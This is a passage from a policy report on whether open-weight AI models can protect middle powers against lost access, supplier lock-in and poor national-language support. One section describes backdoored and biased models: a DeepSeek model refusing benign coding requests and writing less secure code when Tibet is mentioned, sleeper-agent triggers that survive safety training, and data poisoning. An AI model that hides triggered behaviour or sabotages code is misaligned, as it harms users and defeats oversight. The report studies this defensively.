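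The third row is closest to what happened in June 2026. If older closed models already prevent 60% of the loss, an open-weight fallback that could prevent 70% adds only ten percentage points. On these assumptions, open weights would have prevented little of the damage in June. The order matters more as evidence that longer and broader cut-offs could happen.

The estimate depends heavily on the chance of a long cut-off, which nobody knows. The daily loss would probably fall over time as organisations found other ways to work. But the estimate also leaves out a political benefit. A government with a working fallback is harder to pressure because it has less to lose. It must weigh all this against the cost of keeping the fallback ready, most of which is hardware.

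### Hardware, ageing and other limits

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. To save space, operators often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. At that precision, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and processing text requires further memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten of them. A server usually holds eight of these chips, so one copy of the model needs at least two servers. Each copy can serve a limited number of people at once, and a whole civil service would need many copies. Smaller models are far easier to host. Qwen3-235B takes up about 118 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one H200, with a little room to spare.

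Chips bought only for emergencies would sit idle almost all the time. In the first row of the table, a government could expect to need them for 1.8 days a year. It makes more sense to run open models for ordinary work and expand their use in a cut-off, which also keeps staff practised in running them. But few governments have a clear record of doing this, so most of those that advocate open models may not have a fallback that would work if they lost access.

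An open-weight model that runs on an American company's cloud is still exposed to much the same kind of order as Claude. The EU relies on countries outside it for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing, according to figures from EU institutions that Nolan cites. A government could keep using the chips it already owns, but Washington could stop it from buying more, and Washington has much more experience of restricting chips than models. The EU's plan to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years would reduce its dependence on foreign clouds, but not on foreign chips.

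Downloaded models also become outdated as attackers, competitors and other governments move to newer ones. This matters most in cybersecurity, where a defender with an old model may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one can find. The EU wanted access to Mythos to study what it could do, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). No older open model could have served that purpose. A model's age matters less for routine office work. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks.

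A government can replace an ageing fallback model only if somebody keeps publishing better open weights, and at present the best come from China. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models much better than reliance on foreign closed ones, but still a form of dependence. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is more doubtful. He argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that counting on open source to keep middle powers close to the frontier is risky, partly because followers find it easier to keep up early in a technological paradigm than later.

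### The frontier premium and Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of open weights as insurance depends on how far they trail the best closed models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two co-authors at Carnegie (2026), uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The paper combines this premium with the speed of progress to define four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

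In Chokepoint World, progress is fast, and one company or a small group leads by a wide margin with systems that others cannot easily copy. More computing power brings dramatic gains, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. Developers also learn to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The American government then has the means and the motive to restrict access to the best models, and the Carnegie researchers see the June order as an early sign of such restrictions. Tiered Access appears to be the slower version of this world.

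Open weights help most where the gap is small, as it appears to be in the other two scenarios. If progress is also slow (Adopt for Advantage), even an old download stays useful, and losing American models would do limited harm. If progress is fast (Transform or Die), open weights still work as a fallback, but a government has to replace them often and retest its software each time. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly argues that if open models remain competitive, the race at the frontier matters less to many countries.

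A large gap affects the value of a fallback in two opposite ways. It makes a cut-off more likely, since Washington has more to protect, but it also reduces the share of the loss that the fallback can prevent. If the chance of a year-long cut-off rose to 10% and the fallback prevented only 20% of the loss, the fallback would be worth €36.5 million a year, more than in any row of the table, but an expected loss of €146 million a year would remain. Open weights would then be well worth having, but the country would still need another way to keep its access.

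Open-weight models are currently roughly three to eight months behind the newest models, which makes them a reasonable substitute for most ordinary work. They are a poor substitute for tasks that only the newest models can do, and those were the tasks that worried the US government in June.

### Other ways to keep access

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers: specialising in a part of the AI supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging across several suppliers. Open weights matter most for hedging, since the other strategies are mainly meant to make losing access less likely or to build joint alternatives.

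Specialisation gives a country leverage if others cannot do without what it makes. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Carnegie researchers argue that such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. The British minister likewise told the Lords that sovereignty means leverage over key parts of the value chain, and the government's hardware plan includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips.

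Leverage takes years to build, though, and nobody can be sure which companies will be indispensable in the 2030s. A country can also lose its leverage, as Chatham House thinks the UK did when Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Leverage may help a country persuade Washington not to cut off access, or to restore it sooner, but it cannot keep a hospital's software running in the meantime.

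Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who founded the Eurostack Industry Initiative, rejects a version of this strategy that would tie European industry closely to American AI laboratories. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she calls it a recipe for further capture. Her objection is strongest where the supposed leverage comes from hosting American data centres or supplying industrial data, since the European partner would then also depend on the American models. It is weaker for products like ASML's machines, which American chip designers need whichever AI models Europeans use.

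Alignment means committing to one superpower in return for access, investment and security. The UAE used its capital and energy to get good terms when it joined Stargate. Because the superpower's priorities may change, Chatham House advises aligned countries to get written guarantees and keep enough expertise at home to leave if the terms get worse.

The G7's idea of "trusted partners" is a narrower form of alignment. According to Reuters, several delegates at the summit's opening dinner talked to Lutnick about exempting a limited number of partners, which could be countries or companies, from the ban. The exemption would have let these partners use the American models to strengthen their cyber defences. It was still only an idea when the summit closed, and the immediate need for it ended two weeks later when the controls were lifted.

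Such a scheme would offer lawful use of the very best models, which open weights cannot. But Washington would decide who is trusted and for how long. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos at the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, and the ban followed within days. Anthropic had just extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and the ban ended that too. British users also lost access, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. A trusted-partner agreement would protect partners much better if it obliged the United States to give notice or limited the grounds for suspension. None of the reports from Evian mentions such terms.

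Countries that do not want to align can pool their resources. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the June order by proposing that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. A Brookings paper recommends that middle powers make binding agreements to buy from one another, so that new suppliers have reliable customers. Open weights suit such arrangements because each member can keep its own copy of a shared model that the others cannot take away. Sharing is politically difficult, however. Chatham House notes that it works only if countries trust one another and can enforce their agreements, and that most EU states still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies and models.

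Hedging combines some of these options. Japan uses American chips, clouds and frontier models while also paying for Japanese-language models for its government services. Chatham House argues that open-source AI makes hedging more practical, since a country can adapt several open models without depending on any one supplier. It also warns that hedging requires scarce technical skill, costs more than buying everything from one supplier, and may make American, Chinese and European partners suspicious. Hedging therefore suits rich, technically strong states such as Japan and Singapore better than others.

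A country that can afford to hedge can buy closed models and support open ones without contradiction. It can use closed models for the most demanding work while they are available, and open ones to limit the damage if it loses access. The EU did much the same in June 2026, when it published its Open Source Strategy and sought access to Mythos.

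## Avoiding dependence on either the United States or China

Dependence on a foreign supplier can worry a government even if it doesn't expect another cut-off like that of June 2026. If customers cannot leave, the supplier can raise prices or retire a model they rely on, and its home government can use their dependence as leverage in unrelated disputes. Open weights seem to solve this because a ministry can download a model, run it on one company's cloud, move it to another and later replace it with a competitor's model, without joining an American or Chinese bloc.

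Some governments already mix suppliers in this way, and they don't need Beijing's permission to build on Chinese open models. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and the Emirati company G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The UAE had agreed only months earlier to host OpenAI's data centres. Two days after the American order of June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model also built on Qwen, according to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

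### What keeps a customer locked in

Lock-in means that leaving a supplier costs more than staying, even when a better one is available. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes lock-in growing as data collects inside proprietary systems, workers learn skills specific to one platform, and governments become reluctant to disrupt services that citizens use. Open weights reduce some of these sources of lock-in much more than others.

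Open weights help most with interfaces, the formats in which programs send requests to a model. Much of the common software for running open models accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so moving the same model to a new host may take little more than changing an address. Staff still have to adapt and retest applications when they change to a different model.

Open-weight models only partly reduce dependence on cloud companies. Several clouds can offer the same model, so a customer has an alternative when its contract ends. But the contract often also covers storage, databases and security tools, and may require a minimum level of spending. A department that runs Qwen inside one cloud company's proprietary tools can replace Alibaba's model more easily than it can change cloud providers.

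Open weights do least to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Japan's Noetra, a project with 44 investors that is building models for robots and industry, plans a computing cluster with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Brookings points out that relying on Nvidia leaves the project exposed to American jurisdiction, even if its models are entirely Japanese. Open weights do help indirectly, because a chipmaker that has a model's weights can adapt its hardware and software to run the model well. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, list this among China's reasons for supporting open release. Countries without a serious chipmaker gain little from it.

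An organisation that hosts its own model keeps its data and any fine-tuned version in house, whereas a fine-tuned version of a closed model usually stays on the developer's servers. However, the changes that fine-tuning makes to one model's weights do not carry over to a different model, so the part worth keeping is the training examples, which the organisation can use to fine-tune another base model.

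Using open weights can make a shortage of skills a bigger problem. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the leading AI companies increasingly compete on the services and tools around the model, such as hosting, safety tools and help with legal compliance, none of which come with a set of weights. Users have to build these themselves or combine them from other suppliers. Europe has fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies for advanced AI engineers. A small ministry that cannot hire any will probably pay a contractor to run its open model, and may then find the contractor hard to replace.

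Another Lawfare article goes further, comparing Chinese open weights to the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival supplier that was also Chinese, to recover some bargaining power over its network. The article argues that open weights help Chinese suppliers enter a market, where they then sell connected technology. The comparison is persuasive for a government that buys the whole package from Chinese companies, but weaker for one that downloads only the weights. A telecom network needs its maker's parts and engineers, while Qwen can run on American chips in a European data centre.

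### Reliance on the next Chinese release

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which is the main difficulty with using them to stay independent. The Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". This is true only of future releases, because Beijing cannot switch off a model that a government has already downloaded. It can only stop the next one from coming out, which gives it slower and weaker leverage than Washington has over users of American APIs.

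Governments' projects depended on China less at the start of 2026 than the ranking of models would suggest. The Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of these, 50 are language models, and 23 of the 50 build on a disclosed base model. Some use more than one base, which makes 36 uses in all. Consensus Drift, a newsletter by one of the index's authors, counts them by family:

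| Base model | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the total, but the trend favours China. Only one of these projects used Qwen before 2025, and another adopted it in each quarter of that year: two in Thailand, one in the UAE and one in Uganda. At that pace, Chinese models could be the base of about a quarter of new projects by the end of 2027. This projection is based on small numbers and counts projects rather than users, but three of the four projects that adopted Qwen in 2025 are in countries that are important American partners.

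Competition between Chinese developers offers some protection, because a government can turn to DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Z.ai if Alibaba stops publishing weights. That doesn't help if Beijing restricts them all at once. Chinese models also make alternatives harder to finance. Brookings observes that near-frontier weights at very low cost weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. A country can therefore save money for years by using Chinese releases and have no substitute ready if they stop.

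### Political bias and hidden behaviour in a downloaded model

A downloaded Chinese model carries risks even if China keeps publishing new ones. These risks come from what the model writes, and from what it does if its user connects it to tools that can run commands or send messages. The weights are only numbers and cannot send data to Beijing by themselves, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to the company's servers.

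Political bias is the easiest of these risks to show. In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the bias came from the weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, fears that such models will reproduce the party's information controls at scale as other countries adopt the models.

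Censorship also affects non-political tasks such as coding. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, run from its published weights, refused about 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In many of these cases, the model wrote out a full plan in its reasoning before refusing.

Most worryingly, CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet could make DeepSeek-R1's code less secure. When requests had no political content, 19% of the model's programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27% when the researchers asked for control software for an industrial plant and said it was in Tibet. A programmer would have no reason to suspect this effect. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line.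 All these measurements are of DeepSeek models from 2025, and a Kimi or GLM model from late 2026 may do better or worse.

Further training can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity found that the new version answered questions on these topics and still reasoned about as well as the original. But its staff had to know which topics to include. Developers can find a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square by asking about it, but it may take an expert to notice a slanted account of a border dispute or a local politician. The Thai or Polish government would need its own test questions, in its own language.

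Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to remove. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, in which the researchers looked for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models against them, taught some models to hide it better. The experiment shows that a developer could build a model with a secret trigger that survives a buyer's retraining, but not that any Chinese developer has done so.

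Testing can reveal a trigger only if someone tries it or comes close, and no test can cover every prompt. Commercial scanners search downloaded models for malicious code and for tampering with the model's architecture, but a trigger spread across billions of ordinary parameters is much harder to find. Limiting the damage is more practical. An agency can check all generated code with separate tools, keep the model off the internet and require a person to approve anything it does outside a closed environment. These precautions are also sensible with a domestic model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Anyone who trains on text from the open web could pick up such documents.

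### China's draft export controls of October 2026

The continued supply of Chinese weights depends increasingly on Beijing. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), the most restrictive option was to bar public release. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a discussion of limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service. By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was moving towards a tiered system, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to security reviews and the most sensitive models restricted to domestic use.

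On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not sell abroad or may sell only with a licence. The draft would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of these 40 technologies, 23 concern AI.

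According to the translation of the draft's annex in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a model falls into the restricted category if it meets any one of three criteria: it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The third criterion is the most awkward for foreign users because better Chinese models are more likely to need a licence. The draft also restricts advanced agent systems, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors.

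How the draft treats a model depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight versions that run on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | Controlled, but may qualify for automatic licensing |
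| A restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may qualify for automatic licensing |
| Other local deployment of a restricted model abroad | Controlled, needs a licence |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Export prohibited |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

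The exemptions favour the kind of access that leaves middle powers dependent on China. Chinese APIs, which Beijing could order a company to switch off, would be exempt, while downloads that let a country run a model independently would need approval if the model was strong enough. The draft does not restrict weights that are already public, so governments can keep using the models they have. The effect on new releases depends largely on whether automatic licensing is a formality. The commerce ministry says that most AI technologies will remain freely exportable and that the revision is not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry also wants to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

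Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any technology on the draft list, even though the controls are not yet in force. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for both open release and overseas licensing within about a week. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some that it has yet to release, according to Cailian Press's report on the two registrations (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies can carry on selling as usual. Registration is not a licence, so these cases do not show how officials would decide on licences once the controls are in force.

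The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December. Releases have continued, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the strongest open-weight model, less than three weeks after the draft came out. A CNAS commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, and that caution seems right. The Chinese government would soon have the legal means to stop a release, but it has good reasons to allow most of them, since open models win users abroad and help make up for China's shortage of computing power.

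### Meta's turn and the American dispute over open weights

Meta, the American supplier that governments used most, has become a less reliable alternative to Chinese suppliers. Its Llama models were the base in 14 of the 36 cases in the CNAS index, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT. But Meta did not release the weights of its newer Muse Spark model. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed Meta's threshold for high risk before the company added safeguards.

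Safety may not be Meta's only reason for withholding models. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Meta published some models to make capable AI cheap and reduce its closed competitors' earnings, while holding back its most advanced systems. A company that publishes models for this reason can stop whenever its strategy changes. Governments that built on Llama need another base model if they want to keep up. Consensus Drift reports signs that Alibaba is also becoming more closed, and predicts that a tighter supply of open models will lead some governments to adopt Gemma or Mistral and others to train models from scratch.

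In July 2026 American officials were also considering action against the Chinese developers. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Such measures would not bind a ministry in Seoul or Ottawa, but American sites such as Hugging Face might have to stop hosting the files the ministry wanted.

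More than 200 companies and organisations issued an open letter on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs and prevent lock-in to one provider, and they urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reports growing speculation at the time about restrictions on open models, partly because Chinese ones were popular.

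Most of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out servers. DoorDash, Uber and Notion build products on models and benefit when models are cheap. Meta signed while keeping its newest model closed. OpenAI and Google also signed, though they publish some open models and sell their best ones only as a service. Several signatories come from middle powers, including Cohere, Mistral, SAP, Siemens and the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The argument about lock-in can be right despite these interests, but many of these companies would be happy to lock in customers at another layer. A customer who can change models freely may still be tied to Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud.

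Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the accusation that Anthropic wanted to protect its business, and pointed out that a ban on use by American companies would shield American developers from competition without stopping criminals. Anthropic still has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models and because controls on chips and distillation would slow down the Chinese companies that undercut its prices.

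Both sides in this exchange opposed a blanket ban. So did Brookings, which called policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the United States' lead in AI. This gives middle powers some reassurance, but the companies were arguing about American interests, and even the signatories did not commit to any particular future release.

### Modular sovereignty and Pax Silica

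If neither superpower is a dependable source of open models, middle powers may have to produce some of their own. In *Middle power AI agency*, Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", which means keeping some independent capacity at the most important layers of AI and accepting dependence at the others. A coalition of governments would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and carefully governed datasets. Each country's companies and public bodies would then use these shared resources to build their own models and applications. The coalition would still buy American technology, use Chinese or American open weights where it could adapt them cheaply and securely, and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

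Brookings suggests starting with Europe, Japan and South Korea, and with AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies are less dominant, rather than another general chatbot. China is strong in industrial robots, with 54% of the world's new installations in 2024, but buyers of critical infrastructure may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funding instruments can provide only tens of billions.

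The US government may also object. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and, since late June 2026, the EU, which joined after France initially opposed the idea. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

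The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both. But the draft does not mention China, and Brookings notes that its wording is broad enough to cover a project among middle powers that does not involve China. The draft is undated, Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it, and the department declined to comment. It is therefore evidence of what some American officials want, but not yet of American policy.

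Countries still seem able to use open-weight models without siding with either the United States or China. The UAE's K2-Think combines a Chinese base model with a close American partnership, and the draft letter, as Brookings describes it, does not forbid members of Pax Silica from downloading Qwen. Joint projects are more vulnerable to American pressure. If middle powers pooled money to train a model, Washington could call the project duplicative. Brookings expects that it might threaten licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors, or use security ties to discourage countries from taking part.

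The dependence is mutual, since American companies need European lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory chips. Brookings advises against using these as weapons and hopes they will encourage restraint, which may be optimistic given that it describes the US administration as highly transactional. A country that only downloads models can probably avoid choosing a side as long as others keep publishing them. A country that wants to train its own will need thousands of American-designed processors, as Noetra does, and will find it much harder to refuse if Washington asks it to choose.

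## Adapting an open model to a national language

Adapting a model to a national language requires its weights. A customer of a closed model can write to it in Thai, and may be able to fine-tune it through the developer's service, but cannot change its vocabulary or train it on billions of words of new text. Language therefore gives a government a reason to want open-weight models even if it trusts its foreign suppliers. The strength of that reason depends on how badly the leading models handle the language, and on whether adapting a model works better than waiting for the next general one.

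### Why strong models can be weak in a language

Models learn from text, and the web has far more English than Khmer or Ukrainian. *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026), a paper on a question-answering system, cites this imbalance as the reason models struggle with languages like Ukrainian, which have a moderate amount of text. Languages with less text fare worse. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that many English-centred open models do not support Filipino, Lao, Burmese or Khmer at all. They also found that popular open models did acceptably on tests derived from English ones but worse on tests made for Southeast Asia.

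The tokeniser, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that a model processes, adds to the problem. Developers usually build one by starting from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. Common English words appear often enough in the sample to get their own tokens, but most Ukrainian words do not, so the tokeniser splits them into fragments.

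A typical tokeniser splits the sentence "The court rejected the tenant's appeal because he filed it after the deadline" into about 15 tokens, one for each of the 13 words, one for the possessive ending and one for the full stop. The Ukrainian version, "Суд відхилив апеляцію орендаря, бо він подав її після закінчення строку", has 11 words but needs many more tokens. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) measured an average of 2.43 tokens per word for Meta's Llama 4 and 3.90 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 across 100 legal documents. The Ukrainian counts in the table are estimates, calculated by applying those averages to the sentence.

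| Version of the sentence | Tokens | Relative cost | Copies that fit in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15 | 1 | 8,500 |
| Ukrainian, Llama 4 tokeniser | 27 | 1.8 | 4,700 |
| Ukrainian, Qwen 3 tokeniser | 43 | 2.9 | 3,000 |

Providers charge by the token, and a model on a government's own servers does roughly the same amount of computing for each token. A Ukrainian court using Qwen 3 would therefore pay almost three times as much as an English court to process the same sentence. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so the Ukrainian court could also give it only about a third as much text at a time.

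Splitting text into more tokens also makes a language harder for a model to learn, because a given number of training tokens covers less text. AI Singapore, the national programme behind the SEA-LION models, had this problem with its latest version. The new base model's tokeniser produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as that of earlier SEA-LION models, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

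Even a fluent model can lack local knowledge, such as which court hears a tenancy dispute or what a guest should bring to a funeral. Translated tests rarely reveal this because their questions were written for other countries.

### How adaptation works

The team first chooses a base model. Ukraine's digital ministry looked at how well the candidates already processed Ukrainian and how controllable they were during training, according to the Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model*. It also matters whether the developer has published the model as it was before instruction training. OpenAI did not publish this version of gpt-oss, so the Japanese team that adapted it had to start from the instruction-trained model and try not to degrade it.

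The team also has to check the licences of both the base model and any model used to produce the training data. Japan's Swallow project adapted Google's Gemma 2 in 2025 using programming data partly generated with a Llama model. The resulting models were therefore subject to Meta's licence as well as Google's terms, as the project's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* explains. The project later rebuilt its training data so that it could release models under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows free commercial use.

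Teams then collect text. Most begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using a classifier to pick out the right language and then removing duplicates and poor pages. Books, archives and official records are better but harder to get. Ukraine's state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes of material, some of it originally on paper. In November 2026 the project was still asking for volunteers to compare machine-read pages with the original scans, restore missing lines and separate table cells that the software had run together (InternetUA, 2026).

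If the tokeniser is very inefficient, the team can extend or replace it. The first Swallow model, from December 2023, added about 16,000 Japanese tokens to Llama 2, according to AIST, the public research institute that co-develops Swallow. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) describes a new tokeniser for Gemma 3 that fit about 50% more Ukrainian text into each token and made the model run almost 50% faster. But the model has no learned values for the new tokens and needs further training to learn them, so some teams keep the old tokeniser and accept its inefficiency.

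Continued pretraining is the main step. The model predicts each next token in the new text, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. If the new text is all in one language, the model tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, teams mix in English, mathematics and code. The base model's developer has usually kept its training data private, so teams have to approximate the original mixture with public data. Ng and colleagues tried several mixtures in small runs of 10 billion tokens each and settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code.

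Fine-tuning alone may not replace continued pretraining in the national language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used reinforcement learning to try to make models reason step by step in Japanese. A Swallow model that had undergone continued pretraining in Japanese was reasoning entirely in Japanese within a few hundred training steps. An unadapted Qwen 3 model of the same size was still reasoning in English after about 15,000 steps.

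The next step is fine-tuning on instructions and answers, so that the model responds usefully instead of just continuing the text. Much of this data now comes from other models. For SEA-LION's third version, Gemma and Qwen models generated about 5 million of the examples in Southeast Asian languages. This is cheap, but it can pass on the other models' mistakes and foreign turns of phrase.

Native speakers should then test the result. SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test suite, uses questions written in the local language where possible, and native speakers help to plan and build the datasets. Its Filipino culture test covers what to do in everyday situations, and the latest version is no longer multiple choice. Ukraine has a committee of more than 70 experts to judge its national model on language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science. According to InternetUA's report on Ukraine's official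 model ranking (2026), earlier rankings tested Ukrainian mostly through machine translation, which hid mistakes such as phrases copied word for word from another language.

### SEA-LION

SEA-LION has used base models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia. The third version came in two forms, one based on Llama 3.1 and one on Gemma 2. Ng and colleagues chose Gemma because it scored best on multilingual tests, and used Llama to show that their method worked on a weaker base too. The fourth version moved to Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival Southeast Asian model. Version 4.8, from September 2026, uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3. AI Singapore's report gives no reason for the switch to Nemotron, though it lists Nvidia as a co-developer.

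| SEA-LION model | Base model | Data for continued pretraining | SEA-HELM before | SEA-HELM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 200 billion tokens | 41.48 | 61.84 |
| v3, 9B | Gemma 2 | 200 billion tokens | 55.33 | 69.35 |
| v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 150 billion tokens | 46.89 | 51.57 |
| v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5 billion tokens | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The scores for the two versions are not comparable, because AI Singapore revised SEA-HELM in between and added Malay and Burmese. Within version 4.8, the larger model gained most in languages where its base model was weak. Its score rose from 5 to 31 in Burmese and from 22 to 56 in Tamil, but only from 71 to 73 in Indonesian. The smaller model barely changed in Thai (62.9 to 62.6) and still scored only 11 in Burmese.

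Only part of this improvement comes from training on more Southeast Asian text. In version 3, fine-tuning on mostly English instructions raised the average by more than seven points, slightly more than continued pretraining had. In version 4.8, a much larger Nemotron model acted as a teacher during fine-tuning. The smaller model generated answers, the teacher scored each token, and training moved the smaller model towards what the teacher would have written. Some of the gain therefore comes from the larger model's general skill.

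The choice of base model may matter as much as the adaptation. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, already scored 52 on the Tamil language tasks in the older version of SEA-HELM, while Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion, scored 22 in the new one. The tests differ, so this is only a hint, but AI Singapore may have spent part of its effort on version 4.8 training a new base model in language skills that an older one already had.

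### Swallow

The Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST develop the Swallow models with support from Japanese government programmes. They adapted Llama 2 and later Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral's models. The latest generation, from February 2026, is built on OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Nearly half the continued pretraining data is Japanese web text, and the rest includes English, mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning. The team then fine-tuned the models and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers.

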